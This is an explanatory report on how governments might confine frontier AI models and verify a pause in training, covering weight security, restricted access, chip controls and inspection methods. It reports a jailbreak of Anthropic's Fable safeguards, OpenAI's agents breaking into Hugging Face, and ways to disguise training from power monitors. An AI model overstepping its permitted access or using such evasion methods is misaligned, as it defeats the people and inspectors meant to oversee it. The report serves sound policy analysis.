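A developer can't prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy of a model, so deletion doesn't solve the problem. Training creates many copies, because the developer runs instances of the model on different chips and regularly saves versions of the unfinished weights. The developer also has better access to its own hardware than any outside thief would, so it could secretly keep a copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. As a minimum, he suggests monitoring what the developer runs on its chips and watching for weights leaving its systems, but neither would detect a copy that someone had taken earlier.

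Smallpox poses a milder version of this difficulty. Witnesses can confirm that the contents of a particular freezer are gone, but they can't confirm that no other freezer holds the virus. States have tolerated that uncertainty about smallpox. A hidden AI model would be a bigger worry, and a successful restriction would make it worse. While developers keep improving their models, a copy stolen this year will probably be second-rate within a year or two. If all developers stopped, the copy would remain as good as any model in the world, and the state that had kept it would have the advantage the others had given up.

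A developer keeps much more control over a model if approved users can only send questions to its servers than if they receive the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Barnett accepts that authorities might be able to stop a file spreading if only a small group had it, but they would struggle to confirm that they had succeeded. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off a customer by closing the account, because the customer has no copy of the model to run.

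### How well developers guard the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study for RAND, Nevo and colleagues rank a developer's security by the strongest attacker it would probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state hackers |
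| 5 | Those hackers' top-priority operations |

"Securing AI Model Weights", a 2024 RAND report, recommends gathering all copies of a model's weights onto a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. The WHO did much the same with smallpox, gathering the known stocks of the virus into two laboratories. According to the RAND report, a company would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5, the highest of the report's security levels.

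In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter security, roughly at level 3, to resist criminal groups and most insiders. It did not claim that this would stop a state that singled the company out. Its security work in the autumn of 2026 has presumably improved matters, but there was much to improve, since the company found 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

Level 3 might be adequate if the main fear is that criminals will get hold of a model. But states making an agreement also have to worry about other states, whose intelligence services are the attackers at levels 4 and 5. If China could steal a confined American model, the United States would bear the burden of the restriction while its rival had the model anyway, and the same is true in reverse. Better security also conflicts with selling the product. A company that serves a popular model has to run it on many machines, often in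 data centres it doesn't own, and every machine needs the weights. A model with a few dozen approved customers could stay in one or two buildings.

### What supervision can and can't stop

A company that runs a model for others can identify its customers, record their questions, refuse some requests and look for suspicious patterns. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, examined twenty such methods of governing a model in use and judged that fifteen rely on technology that a major commercial provider already uses.

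But he found that they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user isn't especially skilled. None was adequate against a state that runs the model itself and wants to get round the rules. Someone who can retrain a model can also remove the safeguards inside it, although outside controls, such as a cloud provider's refusal to serve the customer, may still work.

Supervising even ordinary customers is difficult. Ansari points out that a cloud company can check the identity of somebody who rents thousands of chips for months. Checking who is behind a stream of small requests is harder, because software generates many of them automatically. A supervisor who reads individual questions also learns a lot about the person asking. Patients and lawyers would have good reason to object to this, and existing law barely covers it.

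### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to some forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to look for flaws in their own and open-source software and repair them before attackers with a similar model could exploit them. Anthropic kept the weights and paid for much of the usage.

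The restriction failed almost immediately. Bloomberg reported that month that a small group of unauthorised people had been using the model through a company that worked for Anthropic. Anthropic said it was investigating. The group appears to have gained access without obtaining the model's weights, which is much less serious because Anthropic could still shut them out. But it was an embarrassing failure for a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Each approved organisation has its own employees and contractors, so approving fifty organisations may mean giving thousands of people access.

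Glasswing's members wanted to protect their own products, and they gained from having access that others were denied. A wider restriction would lack this advantage. Glasswing offers little evidence of how a company that makes its own frontier model would behave if it had to confine that model.

### The order of 12 June

Two months later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a licence before it gave Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, Business Standard reported. He relied on the government's legal power to control exports of civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. According to Mondaq, this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

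American export law also covers "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to an Indian engineer in its office, the law treats that as an export to India. That is why the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, as Fortune (2026) noted.

Anthropic received the order on a Friday afternoon and switched both models off for everyone that night. In principle it could have blocked only foreign users, but AI companies don't normally know their customers' nationalities. Even a nationality check at login would have missed many foreign users because, according to Mondaq, other companies build these models into their own sales systems and programming tools, which automatically send requests on behalf of whoever is using them. An American firm with one foreign contractor could have put Anthropic in breach of the order.

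The two models also show the weakness of software safeguards, a common way to restrict access. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model and differed only in their safeguards. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work, and gave Mythos, with some of those safeguards removed, to a smaller group. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get past Fable's safeguards. A jailbreak that worked completely would in effect give any customer Mythos.

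In its statement, Anthropic distinguished between narrow jailbreaks, which get a few forbidden answers, and universal ones, which unlock nearly everything. It said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable in thousands of hours of testing. The government had described its evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the reported jailbreak involved asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. No developer can currently stop every narrow jailbreak, so Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic relied instead on making jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and on keeping customers' data for thirty days to detect attacks.

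Anthropic is right that a restriction needs some tolerance for failure. If a single leak could close a facility, none would stay open for long. WHO's inspectors grade their findings and ask for improvements, and the rinderpest programme did not shut down an institute that found contaminated samples. But Anthropic also admitted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. When a model has hundreds of millions of users, a government could reasonably decide not to assume that this is a long way off. The company accepts that the authorities should be able to block unsafe releases if they follow a fair and transparent process set out in law, but this order came with very little process.

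Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials the following Monday. Access seems to have returned in stages, with the government relaxing the controls on 30 June. For those eighteen days, a single letter had cut off a popular product worldwide, including for American customers. This worked because the weights were on servers that one American company controlled. Hardly any government could do the same to a technology that people keep at home.

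### Astra's two levels of access

In September, OpenAI chose two levels of access for GPT-6 Astra, which it had judged to be its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber danger in its own safety rules. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. OpenAI planned to widen that access later.

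This lets a company earn money from most of a model's abilities while it withholds the most dangerous ones. It is much cheaper than restricting the whole model, so other companies will probably copy it. Like Fable, it has a weak point, which is that the dangerous ability is still in the model that the public uses. A list of approved customers also gives no protection against the model itself, as when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

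### From one holder to several

These trials show that a company can limit a model to a chosen group, at least roughly and for a few months, and that a government can force a company to do so overnight. In each trial, one company held the weights and could switch the model off. A joint restriction would require several holders to restrict equally capable models at the same time, and nobody has tried that. While Fable and Mythos were off, customers could turn to OpenAI. The approved list would also become pointless once a comparable open-weight model appeared.

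Rival states would also have to agree on who may be approved. The June order used American nationality as its criterion, which suits a government that wants an advantage over other countries, but China would be unlikely to join a restriction on those terms. American and Russian scientists working on smallpox submit their projects to the same WHO committee, which assessed ten in 2018. A committee for AI would have to handle far more applicants, many with money at stake, and might need to oversee facilities that several states run together.

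Two powers could copy the smallpox arrangement more directly. Each would keep its own guarded model and let inspectors check the security. This would be easier to agree on than destroying the models, because neither side would have to prove that it had deleted anything. But while Russia gains very little over the United States by keeping smallpox virus in a freezer, a state with a guarded frontier model could set thousands of copies to work on weapons or on designing the next model, without the weights ever leaving the building. Inspectors would therefore have to know what the model was being used for as well as whether it was secure.

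## Preventing dangerous models from being trained

Someone has to watch a guarded model for as long as it exists, to prevent theft and to see what its keepers do with it. Many proposals would instead stop developers from training dangerous models. Barnett and colleagues point out that once such models exist, governments have to focus on inference, and limits on training help less.

Training a large model is also much harder to hide than running a stolen copy. Every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, so the biggest models need tens of thousands of chips that work as a single system. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus that OpenAI probably spent four to six months training GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, in a Texan data centre larger than Central Park.

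Training also requires data and methods, but those can leak as easily as weights. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to make and deliver. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments should control chip production because a data centre is easy to hide and a chip factory isn't. A data centre the size of Astra's probably wouldn't be easy to hide, but a smaller one could pass for something else.

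### Who makes AI chips

Many companies compete with Nvidia in designing AI chips, the first step in production, but far fewer can manufacture them. AMD and Intel sell AI chips, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei develop their own, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

The manufacturer prints the circuits in layers on a disc of silicon, called a wafer. For the finest circuits, it needs one of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, whose mirrors come only from the German firm Zeiss. The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply it with data quickly. In the last major step, called advanced packaging, a factory joins the processor and the memory into one unit. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates both the printing and the packaging, and *How to Catch a GPU*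 (2026) finds no alternative packager of comparable scale or quality.

| Step | Main suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, Siltronic | Japan, Germany |
| Mirrors for lithography | Zeiss | Germany |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Fabrication of advanced processors | TSMC, for almost all of them | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
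| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |

The campaign group PauseAI names these wafer makers in *Building the Pause Button*. PauseAI also says that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan.

A government could monitor the chip supply chain without tracking every sale. *AI breakout time*, another LessWrong post, observes that a $400 million purchase is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. Those are roughly the prices of a lithography machine and a chip. Shipping one of these machines takes twenty trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

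China has come closest to assembling the whole chain at home, Fithian told Nautilus. It can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. Most of the companies in the table are in countries friendly to the United States, so the United States can use the chain against China. A joint restriction would also need those countries' cooperation. China has some leverage too, because it refines most of the world's rare earths.

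Controlling the factories does not cover chips that customers already have. Barnett thinks finding those chips would be much harder than tracking new production. He also mentions the speculative possibility that a new manufacturing method could remove the bottleneck by making enormous factories unnecessary.

### A ceiling on training

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty based on control of chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. The researchers estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, they estimate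 that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The agreement sorts training runs by the total number of operations:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and the coalition monitors the run.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.

To convert these thresholds into time, take Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. It can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, and 40% of that is a reasonable guess for what a developer gets in practice. Then

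days = operations ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400),

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The upper threshold comes to about 29,000 chip-days, or a month on a thousand chips.

| Training run | Operations | On 1,000 H100s | On 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 10²² | 7 hours | 18 days |
| Upper threshold | 10²⁴ | 29 days | 5 years |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 4 × 10²⁴ | 116 days | 20 years |
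| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | About 5 × 10²⁴ | 145 days | 25 years |

The agreement would forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone with that many could secretly pass the lower threshold in under three weeks, but would need five years to reach the upper one unless they found a way to train across several small clusters.

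This ceiling is very low. Both open-weight models in the table exceed it four or five times over. If Alibaba did use ten trillion word-fragments to train the Qwen model that Willison has on his laptop, that run would have been illegal too. If Fithian's figures are right and all the chips were busy, OpenAI used at least 400 times as many chip-days for Astra as the ceiling allows, on chips that were probably faster than H100s.

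Scher and colleagues defend the low ceiling by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that a limit set too high could be disastrous. They also expect methods to improve before the agreement takes effect, so a model trained at the ceiling would be more capable than one given the same amount of training today. The thresholds could change during negotiations or afterwards.

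Owners of larger clusters would have to put them in monitored data centres, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. The inspectors' main task would be to distinguish inference from training. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant devices on the chips so that owners could use the chips more freely, with fewer inspections.

People could keep using today's models, and the agreement explicitly protects specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Developers could train medium-sized models only with approved methods. A new method in one of these training runs would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

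The research ban would cover work that leads towards superintelligence and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. It would mostly affect machine learning, but could extend to other approaches if they began to look dangerous. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they include it because better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two thirds a year, so a ceiling on compute alone would gradually stop working. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

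A government could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse for freedom, since a small group, which might number fewer than ten people, might gain unrivalled power by building a superintelligence that obeyed them. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. But their reply assumes that somebody could make a superintelligence obey, which they say nobody yet knows how to do. Their case for such intrusive powers therefore depends more on the risk of extinction, and a reader who thinks that risk is very small has little reason to accept the monitoring of researchers.

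### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper that proposes a "hardwired" pause. They include Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the computer scientist David Krueger, who also runs a nonprofit that warns the public about AI. Under the proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones became available. Holliday told Nautilus that the pause might last ten years, and Eichengreen and colleagues think it could last longer if training doesn't become more efficient too quickly.

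Today's AI chips handle both training and inference because both benefit from fast calculation, large memory and quick connections, as Stratechery notes. But training also requires working backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to an error. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs, and it could be set to run only models that had passed safety tests.

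In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds the weights of one model permanently into the circuits. The Canadian company Taalas sells such a chip, the HC1, which runs only Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B. According to *Hardwired*, an article in the newsletter AI Central, Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 word-fragments a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but nobody had tested this independently. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* reports that AMD has agreed to buy the company.

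The HC1 is about as large as a single chip can be, and it holds only eight billion parameters. At that density, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 chips. According to Hardwareluxx's *Taalas HC1*, models with hundreds of billions of parameters could not yet be built into silicon as of early 2026, though Taalas planned a second generation that would run frontier models. The hardwired pause doesn't depend entirely on this design, because other inference-only chips could load an approved model as software. Unlike the HC1, whose weights are fixed in the silicon, those chips would need a lock that their owners couldn't break.

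Analysts quoted by Network World said that most businesses would avoid a chip that runs only one model, since a better model soon makes it worthless. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to remove that problem, because an approved model would stay current for years. But if somebody found a dangerous flaw in the approved model, the chip's owner couldn't correct the built-in weights, and Taalas can alter only chips that haven't left the factory. An approval committee would therefore have to be very sure that a model was safe before it let anyone build it into a million chips.

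Some training would continue. In the English version of their article, published by Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues suggest "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use the old kind of chip for work that they declared and opened to scrutiny. These restricted training environments would let scientists study new methods, including ones that make AI safer, but each would also contain the equipment that the rest of the plan tries to eliminate.

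Producing enough of the new chips would take time, so inspectors would first have to check that the old ones weren't training anything. Fithian admits that the tools for this are still in development. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, sets demanding standards for such tools, and its author knew of no prototype that met them.

### What each plan gives up and takes for granted

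| | Scher and colleagues | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Production of training chips, and frontier training |
| What continues | Use of current models; small and medium training runs; tracked chip production | Use of approved models; research training in preserves |
| Main cost | Lasting inspections and less scientific freedom | Replacement of existing AI chips |
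| Intended length | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | About ten years |
| Technical assumption | Inspectors can keep telling training from inference | Inference-only chips can serve large models and resist conversion |

The two plans differ most in what a country could do if it openly left the agreement. Under the Scher plan, it would still have chips that can train AI models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on pauses between rival states, points out that if compute keeps growing while everyone complies, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frontier. If a country's stock of chips doubled every year during a five-year pause, it would end with 32 times as many, and a training run that took five months at the start could in theory take about five days.

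Scher and colleagues recognise this danger. They estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others time to intervene. Their proposal keeps the chips because people benefit from running current models, and it relies on verification and strong enforcement to manage the added risk. The hardwired pause is a compromise between these options, since people could keep using AI while the stock of training chips shrank. It would be weakest in its first years, when nearly all the old chips would still be running.

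Both plans assume that Washington and Beijing want a pause, provided each can confirm that the other is pausing. Holliday said that political willingness may be the hardest part. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that American voters already want a pause, and notes that 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres in November went against the industry. People can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills, so these results are weak evidence of voters' views on AI. Krueger also cites polls about a pause, which are more relevant, but none of this evidence comes from China.

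A government that wanted to start with a smaller step could cap the share of its developers' compute that goes into making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap of 15% from January 2027, checked by independent auditors. In their example of a company today, the share is 64%. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough, and would use the year to prepare something more durable, such as the plan from Scher's institute. Companies could use the freed compute to serve customers, so they would lose less money than under either of the larger plans.

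### Military chips, old chips and lost income

Armed forces already use AI and won't want foreign inspectors in their data centres. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, but consider an unrestrained race more dangerous. Fithian responds to the general concern about cheating that a secret project would need an enormous number of chips to advance the frontier. This addresses chips in drones or on a ship, where only a small number is needed, but not a large military data centre, which might have enough for such a project.

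Inference-only chips would make that case somewhat easier, because an inspector could check what kind of chips a military data centre held without learning what they were computing. But if the chips ran only approved models, the military's models would need approval too, and generals are unlikely to let a rival state judge a model that chooses targets. They might also want to retrain it during a war. Neither government is likely to sign an agreement that doesn't resolve these problems, and exempting military chips would leave a large gap.

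Existing chips are a problem for both plans. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should search for them, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, however small a share of the total they are. Some people think the search is unnecessary because new chips will soon vastly outnumber old ones. Scher and colleagues also reject voluntary registration, since the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Krueger is more confident, writing that his team's analysis suggests governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips.

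Whether 99.9% is enough depends on the plan. Suppose, for illustration, that the world had 20 million AI chips and governments missed 20,000 of them. If one group had all the missing chips and they matched Astra's, the group would need around two years to repeat Astra's training. But even 20,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in the Scher agreement in a day and a half. The hardwired pause can tolerate more hidden chips because it aims to prevent models well beyond the current frontier, while the Scher agreement would stop much smaller training runs. In practice, the missing chips would probably belong to many owners, which would make either kind of violation slower.

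A pause could also have economic costs. On 14 September, after Amodei called for a slower pace, Nvidia's shares fell 3% and Intel's 6%, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Analysts told the newspaper that companies could keep selling their current models during a pause, and one expected no material slowdown. Krueger likewise says that the hardwired pause wouldn't ruin the American economy, and Eichengreen and colleagues expect states to keep the economic benefits of inference. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would cost industry and investors money, but they think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it.

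The analysts were discussing a pause in new models while chip sales continued, so their optimism doesn't fully apply to the hardwired version, which would end the sale of Nvidia's main products and make companies replace chips they had expected to use for years. Nvidia could sell inference-only chips, but perhaps at lower margins, since more companies might be able to make these simpler chips. Eichengreen and colleagues also warn that the owners of the approved models could become privileged monopolists if regulators didn't restrain them. OpenAI and Anthropic might then profit from a pause, which could help the pause pass but would give their competitors good reason to object.

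### Could someone convert an inference chip?

Holliday argues that neither a person nor an AI could efficiently train a new frontier model on inference-only chips, even with a large number of them. The argument is strongest for chips with built-in weights, such as the HC1. Developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt many problems and reinforcing whatever worked. Most of the computation for this can be inference, but the model's weights have to change as it learns, and the HC1's weights are fixed.

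Small modifications are harder to prevent. The HC1 has some ordinary memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour. Someone could train an adapter on another computer and load it, perhaps to remove the safeguards the model needed for approval. A stricter chip could accept only adapters with official permission, but this would make it less useful to honest customers.

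Even with its weights unchanged, an approved model might be good enough at AI research to find cheaper ways of training. Scher and colleagues want training to stop before it produces such a model, because controlling the model's use would take more invasive measures. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that could scan questions and answers for forbidden research, but it would work only on monitored chips. A hardwired pause would need a similar check if negotiators approved models that capable. They could avoid this by approving only weaker models, but every customer would then be limited to less useful AI for ten years.

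## Checking that others comply

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or stockpile such weapons, and then built the largest biological weapons programme any country has had. The convention gave nobody the right to inspect anything. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

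In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials suspected otherwise but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Diplomats later spent years drafting inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose commercial and military secrets. Both objections also apply to an agreement on AI.

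### What inspectors have caught and missed

Nuclear agreements have had inspectors for decades. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none has gone missing. Its inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. In 1992 they exposed a false declaration by North Korea, which claimed to have separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch. Chemical analysis of the inspectors' samples pointed to several batches.

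Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA missed Iraq's work on uranium enrichment. Inspectors regularly visited the country's main nuclear site and found the declared fuel in place, but their routine visits didn't cover the undeclared buildings where Iraqi scientists were doing this work, some of which were on the same site. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but each country decides whether to accept it.

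The United States and the Soviet Union at first relied on satellites to check compliance with their arms treaties. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 allowed each side to monitor the other from a distance and forbade interference. In 1983 American analysts found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that the radar violated a treaty on missile defence. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles added inspectors, who watched the two sides destroy 2,692 missiles and kept a continuous watch outside one missile factory in each country. Those inspections ended on schedule in 2001, so when the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, it had to rely on its own intelligence.

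Inspectors have been good at checking what a state has declared, and satellites can find large outdoor structures. For example, Korda (2026) notes in *Eyes in the Sky* that open-source researchers discovered 320 new Chinese missile silos in 2021. But the scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, became known only through a defector, and Iraq's enrichment work was exposed only after a war, because both went on inside buildings that looked harmless. AI chips are also kept inside buildings, so undeclared ones could be similarly hard to find.

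### Watching the chips that everyone knows about

*How to Catch a GPU* divides the checking of an AI agreement into three tasks. Inspectors have to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work ("escape"), stop anyone from acquiring new chips outside the system, and detect existing chips that nobody has declared ("hidden capacity"). The paper also considers how small a violator's facility would have to be to make each task impossible.

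For monitored chips, it finds no such size, because inspectors check each chip however few there are. They could visit in person, install cameras, attach sensors to power and network cables, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest borrowing two IAEA practices: using cameras that reveal tampering and checking a building's design to rule out hidden rooms. If inspectors still had doubts, they could have the power cut off. A lower compute threshold would cover more facilities and so cost more, but the methods would still work.

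The hardest part is telling training from inference without reading a company's code, but power use can help. In a large training run, the chips pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the whole building's electricity use rises and falls regularly. Inference has no such steady rhythm because users' requests keep changing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a simple meter on the supply cable could detect this pattern. From five minutes of readings, the meter detected at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs within a day. In small training experiments, that disguise also required roughly two to almost four times as much compute for the same result. However,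 all the power readings were simulated, and some other machines with a regular cycle would also set off the alarm.

Kimpson (2026) tested a related method on real equipment in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded more than 23 hours of its current. He fitted a detector to recordings of permitted work (inference and idling) and set it to raise an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 bouts of training he had hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

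That false-alarm rate is fine for one chip, but 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to combine readings or watch only a sample of the chips. The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. Kimpson found that if an operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes those recordings, the detector can later miss hidden training and give no sign that anything is wrong.

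Power is a less reliable guide to how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, in the worst case, a power reading alone can't rule out hidden work equal to the machine's full official capacity. Rerunning the declared work and adding other restrictions reduced the possible hidden work to about 6% of that capacity. So a power meter might show that someone was training a model, but inspectors would need other evidence that the run had stayed below a limit such as 10²⁴ operations.

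A meter inside each chip could count operations directly. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates twenty hardware tools and finds that those a treaty needs most, including such meters, are the least developed. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop such features, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but they are meant for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them.

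### Keeping count of new chips

To control new chips, inspectors would follow each one from the factory to a monitored data centre. Governments would refuse transfers to anywhere else and shut any factory that inspectors couldn't track. *How to Catch a GPU* describes this as feasible today because so few companies can make the chips and their main components. It gives no facility size at which tracking would fail. If a violator needed fewer chips, it could more easily steal enough from a lorry, and a secret factory for simpler chips would become more practical. But such a factory would still be bigger than the cluster it supplied, so inspectors would lose the ability to find hidden clusters before they lost the ability to find secret factories.

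Checks that help enforce American export controls could also show which methods might work under a wider agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes, among other checks, that an auditor direct a live video tour of a data centre to confirm that restricted chips are where the buyer says they are. A video tour costs less than a visit, but the auditor sees only the building that the owner chooses to show.

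Tracking also leaves out the chips that customers already have. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only about 15% of the total to specific buildings, partly because it has looked only for large sites. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that further work could trace all but around a million of the remaining 4.5 million. That million would be about 5% of all chips, or fifty times the share that Krueger's team expects governments to miss. Governments could demand sales records that Epoch can't get, but they would have to trace nearly all of those million chips to match the team's estimate.

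### Finding hidden clusters

Detection is the first task to become impossible. Without a tip-off, analysts have to recognise a data centre from outside, mostly by its cooling equipment. A cluster as powerful as 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but its heat usually requires tall cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower, so one on a building of that size looks odd. A cluster a tenth as powerful needs only the kind of chillers found on supermarkets and hospitals.

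*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites can find most facilities of 10,000 H100s, which use about 10 megawatts, if nobody has tried to hide them. This estimate rests on one study, in which a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The paper doesn't rule out that clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s could go undetected if their owners hid them, although it describes the largest of these as difficult to conceal.

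These are sizes of facilities, but most agreements limit the size of a training run. Scher and colleagues would limit a run to 10²⁴ operations, and *A Narrow Path* would limit it to 10²⁷. The table below shows how long hidden clusters would take to reach each limit, again assuming that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Hidden H100s | What is visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
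|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like a hospital's | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large cooling plant and power supply | 7 hours | 10 months |

Satellites could therefore help to enforce the higher limit, because a cluster small enough to escape detection would take many years to exceed it. The lower limit is more cautious but much harder to check. Satellites would be almost useless for enforcing it, because a thousand chips in an unremarkable building could exceed it in a month. Inspectors would have to trace nearly every chip through sales records and informants.

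### A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates how much power a state would need to run 100,000 hidden H100s. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 70 megawatts. The rest of the servers and the network would bring the total to about 150 megawatts, and newer, denser chips might push it to 200.

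Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Cooling towers that removed 150 megawatts of heat by evaporation would use about 5,400 tonnes of water a day, enough to fill two Olympic swimming pools. The chips would have cost around $3 billion, and a gap that large would be hard to hide in the sales records.

Analysts would probably find such a site if it stood on open ground, since it uses fifteen times as much power as the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. A thermal image can also show whether it is running. DataCentreNews UK describes a satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, in which warm cooling systems and transformers show which parts are active. But bitcoin mines and AI clusters both give off heat, and Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that satellites can tell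 AI data centres from other kinds. Someone would therefore have to go inside to check.

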